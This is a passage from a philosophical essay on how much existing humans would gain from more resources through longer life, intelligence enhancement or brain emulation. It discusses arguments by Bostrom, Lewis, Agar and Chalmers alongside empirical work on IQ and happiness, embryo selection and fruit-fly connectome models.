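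With Bostrom's curvature, that 1% chance is still worth 18 times as much as 40 certain years. With a 3% discount, it is worth about a third of one year. Prudential longtermism can therefore hold under diminishing returns, but not under a steady discount, whether the discount reflects impatience or fading connection. But if a tenth of the connection never fades, the chance is worth about 1,000 years. Anyone who doubts that small chances of enormous benefits should dominate a decision will still resist the argument.

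### One long life or seventeen ordinary ones

If the late centuries of a life resemble a gift to a successor, the resources could go to an actual successor instead. The resources that keep one person alive for 1,400 years could support about 17 people, one after another, for 80 years each. Gregory Lewis argues in *How much life does a man need?* that they should be used this way, and that extending lives is therefore immoral.

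He starts from the claim that the universe can support only a finite amount of life. He then adopts a prioritarian view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and he applies this to possible people as well as actual ones. The value of an outcome is

**G(w₁) + G(w₂) + … + G(wₙ),**

where each w is the welfare of one whole life, and G rises more and more slowly as w increases. The first eighty years of a new life then add more value than another eighty years for someone who has already had eighty. If G had the same curvature as Bostrom's formula and each year contained the same welfare, 17 lives of 80 years would be worth about twice as much as one life of 1,360.

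Gregory Lewis also asks the reader to imagine ten possible people who don't know which of them will exist. They can choose a rule that gives each of them 70 years, or one that gives one of them 700 years and the others nothing. He thinks they would choose 70 years each.

The same reasoning seems to favour 20 lives of 35 years, or billions of lives lasting a fraction of a second. Gregory Lewis calls this problem "Logan's sprint". He answers that childhood is partly preparation for adulthood, which brings love, art and children of one's own, and very short lives would end before any of that. After that, he thinks, each extra year adds less, because people tend to do the most valuable things first. Judging by which gambles he would take himself, he puts the best lifespan at perhaps 50 to 60 years, shorter than the present one.

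That figure is hard to take seriously as an estimate, and he warns that biases could distort such judgements. He also admits that if returns to longer life don't diminish, the best lifespan might be very long or even unlimited. The goods of a fifth century of life might be as far beyond a 60-year-old as the goods of adulthood are beyond a child, but nobody has lived long enough to know.

Most people's intuitions also favour the person who already exists. The philosopher John Broome observes that we think it better to save a baby than to let her die and have her parents replace her with another. But he is not sure that it is better to give a 100-year-old another 100 years than to have a new person live for 100 years.

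In *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius examined two theories that might justify preferring longer lives. Under one, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some positive critical level. If that level equals 20 good years, one life of 1,360 years counts for 1,340, while 17 lives of 80 years count for only 1,020, because the critical level is subtracted once for the long life and 17 times for the shorter ones. But the theory also implies that the world is worse for containing a happy child who dies at ten, even if nobody else is affected.

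The other theory, comparativism, says that an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. In a version that Arrhenius later proposed, each existing person's shortfall from their best available outcome is subtracted from the total. In the long-life outcome, the one person lives 1,360 years and has no shortfall. The other 16 people add no shortfall either, because they never exist in that outcome. In the alternative, the 17 people also live 1,360 years in total, but the first person could have lived 1,280 years longer, so the score is only 80.

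Gregory Lewis thinks this theory fails badly when there are more options. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10. Three alternatives would each raise this to 11 and create the same three happy people, one with a welfare of 10 and two with a welfare of 1. The alternatives differ only in which of the three gets the 10. Each has a total welfare of 23, but two people fall 9 short of what they could have had, so it scores 23 − 18 = 5. Creating nobody scores 10 − 1 = 9, because the existing person misses out on only 1. The theory therefore implies that creating nobody is best, which is very hard to accept.

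Defenders of the person-affecting view have a simpler reply to the argument for replacement. Refusing to extend a life takes centuries away from someone who exists, while extending it takes nothing from anyone, because the 16 others will never exist. Gregory Lewis accepts that on this view life extension is very good. His objection is that the view can rank outcomes in a circle:

| | Ann | Ben | Cat |
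|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 2 | 1 | never exists |
| Outcome 2 | never exists | 2 | 1 |
| Outcome 3 | 1 | never exists | 2 |

If only people who exist in both outcomes count, outcome 2 is better than 1 because Ben gains, 3 is better than 2 because Cat gains, and 1 is better than 3 because Ann gains. This circular ranking is a serious problem for the view as a complete theory. It matters less for a person deciding whether to go on living, because that person exists whichever option they choose. Fading psychological connections are a bigger problem here, because the more the person in year 900 resembles a newcomer, the weaker the reason to prefer them to an actual newcomer.

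The argument for replacement is hard to use in favour of more human lives, because none of its steps requires the new lives to be human. Digital minds could probably live well on far fewer resources, so the argument, applied consistently, supports replacing both the 1,400-year-old and the 17 successors with digital minds. This leads to policy B, under which humans get nothing.

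## A person with greatly enhanced intelligence

Bostrom's 2003 essay also suggested that people could use the resources of space to expand their mental powers. That would raise k, the capacity for welfare in the formula for lifetime welfare. But a person can have a capacity for welfare and not benefit from it, like someone with a superb ear for music who never hears any.

Even a free enhancement can make a ten-thousandth of resources look worse compared with having everything, if it raises k, which multiplies the benefit of consumption in the formula. In the earlier example with a logarithmic benefit of consumption, a cheerful person with a b of 20 and a k of 1 got 79% of the possible welfare under policy C. If a free treatment raises k to 10 under both policies, the fraction falls to 63%, because baseline happiness makes up less of the total. The yearly loss from not having everything rises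 from 9.2 units to 92.

### What intelligence adds on each theory of welfare

If welfare consists of pleasure, intelligence raises k only if it lets people feel more pleasure. A more intelligent listener might enjoy a symphony more because they notice how it is built. But reasoning and enjoyment are different abilities, and a person could become a far better mathematician while enjoying a hot bath no more than before.

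On desire theories of welfare, greater intelligence benefits people by making them better at getting what they want, but it also gives them more desires. Suppose someone used to satisfy nine of their ten desires and, after enhancement, satisfies 900 of 1,000. Their welfare is unchanged if it depends on the proportion of desires satisfied, but 100 times higher if it depends on the number. They may also need more resources, because some of the new desires, such as founding a city on another planet, could take a great deal to satisfy.

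Intelligence has the most direct role in objective list theories, on which knowledge, friendship and achievement are good in themselves. Someone who can follow a proof too long for any present human to hold in mind has knowledge that nobody has now. Not all of these goods need a large share of resources. Digital minds could make a discovery once and share it with everyone using almost no resources, so humans would need resources only to become able to understand it. Achievement is harder to share, since reading somebody else's proof isn't the same as finding it.

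### Bostrom's argument for becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that most people could benefit from capacities far beyond the human range. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. The three capacities he lists are staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. A person of ordinary intelligence who stayed healthy for a thousand years would therefore count as posthuman.

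Applied to intelligence, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. People want better minds, and societies spend heavily on improving them through education.
2. People who already have great ability seem at least as eager for more as people with less, even apart from the money and esteem it brings.
3. People who have an ability are generally better judges of what more of it is worth than people who lack it.
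4. So greater ability is probably good for its own sake, at least up to the top of the human range.
5. It would be implausible for the benefits to stop exactly where the human range stops.
6. Posthumans could have far more kinds of thoughts, feelings and lives than humans can, so some of the best ones are probably closed to us.
7. A human could become posthuman and still be the same person.
8. So becoming posthuman could be very good for most humans.

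Bostrom presents this as plausible, not proven. The second step is the weakest, and he admits that it relies on anecdotes and his own observations. He imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints, and guesses that the most musical would work at least as hard at their music as the others. But he notes that they may have become so musical because they cared more about music to begin with. In that case, their eagerness would be evidence of their tastes, but little evidence of how much musical ability is worth to anyone else.

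For the sixth step, Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea. It would be reasonable to expect something valuable there before anybody has explored it. He also compares us to children who can't see why romantic love matters so much to adults. This explains why we might fail to imagine the best posthuman lives, but it doesn't show that they exist. A larger range of possible lives also includes more terrible ones. Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, so people would need a way to tell which ones before they changed themselves.

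He also leaves out what enhancement would cost, which matters most for policy C.

### Intelligence and happiness within the human range

On average, more intelligent people are hardly happier than others. Gonzalez-Mulé, Carter and Mount (2017), in *Are smarter people happier?*, combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.11 between general mental ability and life satisfaction, so differences in ability account for only about 1% of the differences in satisfaction. According to Jarrett (2017), in *Smarter people are happier, says new analysis involving 80,000 participants*, the figure comes from 33 papers with nearly 50,000 participants and was not statistically significant. The analysis suggests that intelligence helps mainly by getting people better-paid and more interesting jobs. Intelligence could no longer help in that way in an economy where digital minds do nearly all the work.

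Other researchers found no relationship between intelligence and happiness. *Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?* (Veenhoven and Choi, 2012) reviewed 23 studies of 15,827 people. One of these studies followed exceptionally gifted schoolchildren, and forty years later those with IQs above 180 were no happier than those with IQs above 140. *Is IQ related to happiness and life satisfaction?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a correlation of −0.04 between IQ and how happy 3,688 people said they felt at that moment.

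These are only correlations, so something else could be hiding a benefit. In *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* (2024), Armitage, Wootton and colleagues used genes to try to isolate the effect of intelligence. Each child inherits a random selection of their parents' genetic variants, which makes inheritance a little like a randomised trial. If variants that raise intelligence also go with greater wellbeing, intelligence probably increases wellbeing. They found a total effect of almost exactly zero, which became slightly negative (−0.04) when they held years of schooling fixed. They also surveyed 3,179 young adults and found no sign that the relationship changes direction or levels off among the most intelligent.

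Studies conflict on how happy very intelligent adults are. Dolan (2026), in *Is intelligence related to happiness?*, describes one in which members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on intelligence tests, were less happy than average. In a German study, gifted adults were about as satisfied with their lives as everyone else. The German result seems more informative, because people who join Mensa may not be typical of intelligent people. Intelligence does seem to protect people from some kinds of misery. Among more than 270,000 Norwegian conscripts, those with higher intelligence scores had lower rates of diagnosis for nearly every mental disorder studied, except bipolar disorder.

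None of this measures k, which is about how much a person gains from having more. A study of several thousand Americans that Dolan describes comes closer. People who were good with numbers were especially satisfied with their lives if they had high incomes, but on low incomes they were less satisfied than equally poor people who were worse with numbers. A larger k would produce this pattern, but the researchers suspect that numerate people compare their incomes with other people's more often.

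Some of the benefit of intelligence itself may also come from comparison. Nikolaev and McGee (2016), in *Relative Verbal Intelligence and Happiness*, found that having better verbal skills than one's peers was strongly associated with happiness, while the link with verbal intelligence itself was small. A person with enhanced intelligence might therefore enjoy it less once the people around them were enhanced too.

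The evidence suggests that intelligence does not automatically bring pleasure, which makes the third step of Bostrom's argument awkward for hedonists. If very able people want more ability even though it has not made them happier, they either value something besides happiness or are wrong about what is good for them.

But studies like these reveal little about minds far beyond the human range. An IQ score ranks people against each other and doesn't measure how much more one mind can do than another. Everyone in these studies has broadly the same kind of brain and lives in a society built for people of average ability. Comparing clever chimpanzees with dull ones would not tell us how much language adds to a life. The questionnaires also measure only happiness and satisfaction, so they leave out knowledge and achievement, where the case that intelligence improves a life is strongest.

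### What enhancement can do now

Parents who conceive through IVF can already choose among embryos by predicted intelligence. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes predictions that Nucleus, an American company, published in September. With ten embryos, Nucleus expects the one with the highest predicted score to have an IQ 7.2 points above that of an average embryo. Its larger figure of 14.3 points compares the highest-scoring embryo with the lowest, so it overstates the gain over picking an embryo at random. The company charges $5,999, according to Particle.news' *Nucleus Genomics Unveils IVF Embryo Ranking by IQ, Health and Traits*.

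The technique has improved a lot. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the best genetic scores of 2016, put the gain from ten embryos at about 3 IQ points. The new figure is still a projection. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 adult siblings, and nobody has yet measured the intelligence of children selected this way. In September an American advertising watchdog recommended that the company change or drop some of its claims, including that it can identify which embryo will have the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says there is too little evidence to offer this kind of screening to patients. Scientists are divided (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*).

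Even if the predictions are right, choosing an embryo only determines which of several possible people will exist, so it doesn't make anyone more intelligent or raise anyone's k. Policy C is about how well off particular humans could be, so an enhancement counts for it only if it works on someone who already exists, or at least on an embryo that would have developed anyway.

Drugs do work on existing people, but not very well. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials of three stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tests by about a fifth of a standard deviation. An IQ gain of that size would be about three points. Modafinil had roughly half that effect, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people these drugs before asking them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit into a knapsack.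 On the drugs, people tried harder, but their effort was less effective.

Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals directly from the brain, have produced more dramatic results. Card and colleagues (2024) placed electrodes in the brain of a man who could barely speak because of motor neurone disease. A computer turned his attempted speech into text with about 97% accuracy, at around 32 words per minute. Ordinary conversation is several times faster. This was an enormous improvement for him, but it restored an ability that most people already have.

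### Which enhancements would keep costing more

A safe genetic treatment that made an existing person far more intelligent could be like a cheap cure for ageing. Each person would need it only once and could afford it under either policy, so it would have the same effect as the free treatment.

A larger brain, or a computer attached to the brain, would need energy and maintenance for as long as the person used it, and a bigger one would need more. People with more resources could then keep buying more intelligence.

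Bostrom says that $100 benefits a millionaire much less than a pauper, but that the benefit of further mental ability doesn't seem to fall off in the same way. In a footnote, he admits that it is hard to tell whether this benefit stays constant, rises or falls. Even if it doesn't fall off as the benefit of money does, policy C could still do well, because each gain in ability might require far more resources than the last.

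Selecting embryos for intelligence has diminishing returns. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the gain depends on how much embryos from the same parents differ and how accurately a score predicts those differences. Nucleus's figures imply that its predictions for such embryos typically differ from the average by about 4.7 IQ points. If the predictions follow a bell curve, choosing the best of 100 embryos would gain about 12 points, the best of 1,000 about 15, and the best of a million about 23. Testing 10,000 times as many embryos therefore roughly doubles the gain.

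Now suppose instead that capacity grows in proportion to spending, with no limit. A person spends s on capacity and c on consumption each year, and the benefit of consumption has a ceiling. If each unit of spending buys one unit of capacity, yearly welfare is

**s × (1 − 1/c).**

The person does best by consuming the square root of their income, measured in multiples of subsistence, and spending the rest on capacity. Under policy C, they receive a million times subsistence a year, consume 1,000 and spend 999,000 on capacity, for about 998,000 units of welfare. Under policy A, they receive 10¹⁰ times subsistence and get almost 10 billion units. Policy C therefore gives them about 0.01% of the welfare they would have under policy A, even though their consumption under C provides 99.9% of the benefit that consumption can.

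If capacity grows with the logarithm of spending, the result is much milder. Let an ordinary human have a k of 1, and let each tenfold increase in spending add a fixed amount, a:

**k = 1 + a × log₁₀(s).**

If a is 1, each tenfold increase adds as much capacity as an ordinary human starts with. Someone who spends nearly everything on capacity reaches a k of about 7 under policy C and 11 under policy A, so policy C gives them 64% of the possible welfare. The table compares these cases with others. In all of them, the benefit of consumption is close to its ceiling.

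| How capacity grows | k under policy C | k under policy A | Policy C, as a fraction of policy A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treatment raises it to 5 | 5 | 5 | over 99.99% |
| In proportion to spending, up to 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | over 99.99% |
| By 0.03 with every tenfold increase | 1.18 | 1.3 | 91% |
| By 1 with every tenfold increase | 7 | 11 | 64% |
| In proportion to spending, without limit | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁰ | 0.01% |

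People would get 90% if each tenfold increase in spending added no more than about a thirtieth of an ordinary human's capacity. They would also get 90% if cheap one-off treatments first raised everybody's capacity to 30 and each tenfold increase then added up to one whole unit, because 36 is 90% of 40. Cheap enhancement can therefore help the case for policy C, since expensive enhancement then adds proportionally less.

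If the benefit of consumption is logarithmic too, the 64% falls to about 37%. Greater intelligence could also make people want new things. In Trammell's model, a mind that could appreciate many more kinds of art or experience would have more irreplaceable goods to pay for. But many of these goods would probably be as cheap to copy as a recording, so people could afford them on a small budget.

Nobody knows how capacity would grow with spending in a real enhanced brain. Proportional growth seems unlikely for a single mind, because twice as much memory doesn't let a person pay attention to twice as many things or understand them twice as well. Logarithmic growth is a better guess, but the right value of *a* could be almost anything. Proportional growth would be more natural for someone who spent the money on copies of themselves.

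### Agar's case for stopping near the human range

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks a person could become too intelligent for their own good. He accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities "to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings" (quoted in *Truly Human Enhancement*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He opposes radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that. Agar distinguishes two standards for judging enhancement, which John Danaher discusses in his blog post *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014). A bigger improvement in an ability is always worth more by the objective standard. Its worth by the anthropocentric standard depends on what humans care about, so beyond some point a bigger improvement can be worth less.

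One of Agar's examples is a brain implant that lets a person calculate chess positions as fast as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. The person would win more games but lose the experience of slowly getting better at chess, which is much of the reason for playing. Progress Educational Trust's *Truly Human Enhancement*, another review of Agar's book, objects that people with the implant might still bring their own ingenuity to the game. Bostrom replies more generally that people can take on harder challenges if the old ones become too easy, and that somebody who has learned to love Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song.

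The chess example is a good argument against an implant that supplies the right move. It is less convincing against an enhancement that deepens people's understanding of chess, since grandmasters don't seem to get less out of the game than beginners do. Agar's worry is stronger for relationships. A woman who became vastly more intelligent than her husband might find his conversation as limited as a toddler's. Parents love talking to their toddlers, but few would want a spouse who could only talk at that level. Bostrom avoids this problem by assuming a society with many posthumans, but that doesn't help the husband unless he is enhanced too.

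Davies's *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* discusses the related idea that people should have some preference for the values in their present way of life, even if enhancement promises significant goods. That seems reasonable, but a large enough benefit can outweigh that preference. Agar's boundary is also hard to keep fixed. If most people took a moderate enhancement, the range of what is currently possible for humans would shift, and the next step up would count as moderate too.

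If Agar is right, policy C looks better. People would gain most from abilities near the top of the human range, and a million times subsistence a year should be enough to reach them. The other 99.99% of resources could make people far more intelligent, but no better off.

### Whether the enhanced person is still the one who benefits

Another objection is that a radically enhanced person might not be the same person. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, turning into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have had the better life, even by Bloggs's own standards. But if Bloggs loses his memories, goals and personality along the way, he stops existing and someone else gets Haydn's life.

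Bostrom thinks a person could survive becoming posthuman. He says the case for survival is strongest if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, add abilities without removing old ones, and fit the person's life story. The person should also still use their old abilities sometimes, and keep their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships. It may be hard to meet all these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) notes that biomedical enhancements work on particular traits and so involve trade-offs, which makes it risky to assume that nothing would be lost.

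His best argument is that everyone has already gone through a similar change. An adult has far greater mental powers than an infant and remembers nothing of infancy, yet nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune. If humans normally went on to develop posthuman minds, we would pity anyone who didn't.

The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because infants have no marriages, careers or convictions to lose. Bostrom accepts that a man might be worse off as a posthuman if his deepest commitment is to a wife who wants him to stay human, though he thinks such cases are unusual. An adult's situation is also closer to that of McMahan's imaginary patient, who must lose all memories to be cured, than to an infant's, though a treatment that kept the patient's memories would be much easier to accept.

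Having more resources could also be less of an advantage if greater enhancement weakened a person's connection to their present self. Suppose a person would be 80% connected to their present self with a k of 7 under policy C, but only 50% connected with a k of 11 under policy A. If people care about future welfare in proportion to connection, the present person has 5.6 units at stake under policy C and 5.5 under policy A. Policy A is never worse for them, because someone with all the resources could choose to stop at 7. But the extra resources would be worth nothing to the person deciding today, although they would be worth a great deal to the person who ended up with a k of 11.

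## A person whose mind runs on a computer

A biological body limits how much a person can usefully buy, because they have only one brain and a limited number of waking hours each day. An emulated person, whose mind runs as software copied from a brain, would have fewer such limits. With more computing power, they could think faster, store back-ups, run as several copies, or change how their mind works. Whether policy C would still give them nearly everything they could want depends on which of these they could keep buying.

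### How to emulate a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A chatbot trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of that person would find the memory or report that it was gone.

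Emulating a brain would take roughly five steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians fix it with chemicals, which stops its structure from decaying.
2. Scan it. A machine cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one.
3. Reconstruct the wiring. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the points where one neuron signals to another. People then correct its mistakes. Neuroscientists call the finished wiring diagram a connectome.
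4. Build a model. Equations describe how each neuron and synapse behaves, and researchers adjust them to match recordings from living brains.
5. Run the model, with a real or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

Existing methods can preserve the connections between neurons in a large brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* describes how the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize for doing this across an entire pig brain, in a form that should last for centuries. Intact connections alone don't prove that the method preserves the information in a brain, and the Foundation's president called for an open debate about whether it does.

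The cost of reconstruction fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the first connectome, that of a roundworm, to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so reconstructing one would cost more than $8 trillion even at $100 per neuron, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

### What researchers have reproduced so far

The fruit fly is the most complex animal with a complete connectome. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published in 2024, maps the brain of a female fly but not her nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord.

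*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of about 127,400 neurons built from this map. Every neuron follows the same rule. It adds up incoming signals, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Shiu and colleagues based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and had only one number left to adjust.

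When researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis for feeding also became active. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. They also used the model to predict which of 106 neuron types would make a living fly extend its proboscis, then used light to activate each type in real flies. Ten of the 11 types predicted to cause extension did so, as did four of the other 95.

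These results are impressive for such a crude model, but it covers only a few reflexes. It leaves out the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and its neurons are silent unless something activates them. That silence may be why the model did not predict the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by quietening another neuron that would otherwise suppress the feeding circuit.

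In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a replica of a fly's brain controlling a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but cannot form memories because its connections never change. On the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use, a completely static network belongs at the pure-simulation end.

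Newer maps include the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps the brain and nerve cord of one animal, so researchers can trace the roughly 1,300 neurons that carry signals down from the brain. In September, Google Research announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system in *A connectomics milestone*. That system has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

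Hobbyists soon produced demonstrations of the male fly playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one track and couldn't play others. In some projects, a separate learning program produced most of the behavior, and the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

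Researchers presented a more careful model at a neuroscience conference in November. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes how they linked the wiring to 96 leg muscles and thousands of bristles and other sensors in a digital body. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn. The model therefore reproduces part of how a fly steers, but not how it learns or chooses where to go.

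Work on mammals is much less advanced. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of these neurons. The map is not a running model, so it doesn't reproduce any behaviour. A similar sample of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104.

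A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a model needs. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, point out that counting the synapses between two neurons doesn't show how strongly one affects the other, and that a map records the brain at only one moment. This matters more for people than for flies. Mineault notes that fly brains are very alike and that their wiring drives much of a fly's behavior, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. A model of a typical fly may therefore be good enough for a biologist, but emulating a person would require a model of that particular person's brain.

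Stanford researchers plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A model trained to match recordings would probably be a simulation, so it would not move anyone's mind onto a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

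### Whether the upload would be the same person

Even if the technology works and emulations are conscious, a person deciding whether to upload would want to know whether they would wake up in the computer or die and leave a replica behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 for uploading gradually. He imagined doctors replacing 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. The man surely survives the first month. Each later replacement is just as small, so he should survive those too, and after 100 months his whole mind runs on circuits. Chalmers wrote that he would happily upload this way.

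One objection is that small steps can add up to a large change, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain and no single removal seems to destroy it. The comparison is imperfect because a heap shrinks with every grain, while Dave's memories and character are the same in month 100 as in month one. A better objection is that his consciousness might fade while the circuits kept him saying that he felt fine. Chalmers thought this unlikely, because Dave would have to be thoroughly wrong about his own experience while reasoning perfectly well about everything else.

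Chalmers also set out an opposing argument. If a scanner makes a digital Dave without harming the biological one, the biological Dave is plainly still Dave, so the digital one seems to be somebody else. Destroying the original a moment later can't turn the copy into him. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person is a living organism. On that view, no upload is the same person, because the organism dies no matter how slowly the doctors work.

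Chalmers's argument gives the least reassurance about the kind of uploading described in the five steps above, which kills the brain and slices it up before anything runs. Gradual uploading would need devices that replace working neurons in a living brain, and mapping the brains of dead flies doesn't bring such devices any closer. Still, if Dave would survive gradual replacement over 100 months, it is hard to say why he wouldn't survive it over 100 minutes, and a very fast replacement starts to resemble a scan.

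Nobody has settled whether an upload would be the same person as the original, so anyone who uploads is taking a gamble. Suppose that an ageless person could expect 1,400 biological years, or 14,000 subjective years as an upload. If every year counts equally, uploading is the better bet as long as the chance that the upload would be them is above 10%. If each extra year counts for less, at the rate Bostrom uses, the chance has to be above 18%. Most people would want much better odds than either before agreeing to a procedure that slices up their brain.

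If the upload is a different person, the person who uploaded gains nothing from the resources spent on it, so emulation gives existing humans no reason to want more than policy C offers. The rest of this section assumes that the upload is the same person.

### Running faster

A faster mind could fit more subjective time into a calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the cost would rise almost in proportion to speed, up to speeds well above human ones. Running twice as fast would need close to twice the hardware, because a brain is made of many parts working at once. If ten times as many processors share the neurons, each has a tenth as many to update and can finish in about a tenth of the time.

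If some amount of hardware runs a person at the speed of a biological brain, ten times as much would give them about ten subjective years per calendar year. Over 50 calendar years, they would have about 500 years of experience.

To uploaded people running at ten times normal speed, the rest of the world would seem slow. A biological friend's three-second pause would seem to last thirty seconds, and birthdays would come once every ten subjective years. These people would probably spend most of their time with each other in virtual places, which a computer would also have to run ten times as fast. At a thousand times normal speed, a signal that takes a tenth of a second to arrive would seem to take 100 seconds, so friends would have to keep their hardware close together.

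Proportional cost also can't last forever, because some steps in a computation have to wait for others. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives the standard formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f/n].**

Here f is the fraction of the work that processors can do side by side, and n is the number of processors. If f is 99%, ten processors make a mind 9.2 times as fast and a thousand make it 91 times as fast, but no number can make it more than 100 times as fast. Sotala suggests that more processors might instead give a mind something like a larger working memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing power does.

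These limits favor policy C. In the earlier example, each person has a million times subsistence a year under policy C and 10¹⁰ times under policy A. For an emulated person, subsistence here means the resources needed to run at ordinary speed. The table shows what happens if they spend everything on speed and every subjective year is equally good.

| How speed grows with hardware | Subjective years per calendar year, policy C | Subjective years per calendar year, policy A | Policy C, as a fraction of policy A |
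|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion, up to 1,000 times | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| By Amdahl's law, with f at 99% | about 100 | about 100 | 99.99% |
| In proportion, up to 100 million times | 1 million | 100 million | 1% |
| In proportion, without limit | 1 million | 10 billion | 0.01% |

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. If the limit is thousands of times human speed, people could reach it under either policy. If it is five million times, policy C would give them only 20% of the subjective years they could have had. Shulman and Bostrom also expect each further increase in speed to require more resources as speeds approach technological limits, which would narrow the gap.

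Speed makes less difference when resources are a fixed stock of fuel. If energy use is proportional to speed, a year of experience takes the same energy at any speed. Running faster doesn't make the fuel last for more years of experience, but it lets a person use more of it before the stars burn out. Each person's share of the reachable universe under policy C could support about 10²¹ ordinary lifetimes, but the stars will last for only about 10¹² lifetimes. To use the whole share, one person would have to run a billion times as fast as a biological brain, or faster still if an emulated life takes less energy than a biological one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest much lower speeds.

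### Whether time that feels longer counts for more

These calculations assume that a clock hour that feels like ten hours is worth ten hours. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of what a person gains from a longer life. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has questioned whether felt duration matters in this way. He argues that no known account of what felt duration consists in makes it plausible that a pain is worse because it feels longer. The idea seems natural because how well a life goes depends on what it is like for the person living it.

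Two simple accounts of felt duration show the difficulty. If it is a belief about how long something lasted, then a patient who has a minute of toothache but believes it lasted an hour has had an hour's worth of pain, which seems wrong. If it is the number of things a person notices each second, then a driver who notices every detail of a skid has a longer fright than one who notices little, but it isn't obvious that noticing more makes the fright worse.

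A fast emulation differs from both the patient and the driver because everything in its mind speeds up together. It goes through every stage of an hour's toothache in six minutes. If only those six minutes counted, then slowing an emulation down would make its pleasures count for more. At a thousandth of normal speed, on about a thousandth of the hardware, a pleasant six-hour afternoon would last 250 days and be worth 250 days of pleasure. It is hard to believe that slowing a computer down could add so much value. Subjective time therefore seems the better measure for emulations, though Mogensen's doubts are a reason not to be certain.

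The doubts about counting subjective time also mostly concern pleasure and pain. A person who lives ten subjective years in one calendar year can still read ten years' worth of books and write ten years' worth of letters. If knowledge, achievement or satisfied desires are good for people in themselves, most of the gain from living faster remains, whether pleasure and pain should be measured in subjective or calendar time.

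### Lasting longer with back-ups

An emulated person who saved a copy every night would lose at most a day of memories in an accident. They would die for good only if every copy were destroyed. Suppose they keep copies at three sites, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replace any they lose. The chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million, and with six sites the chance of losing them all falls to one in a trillion.

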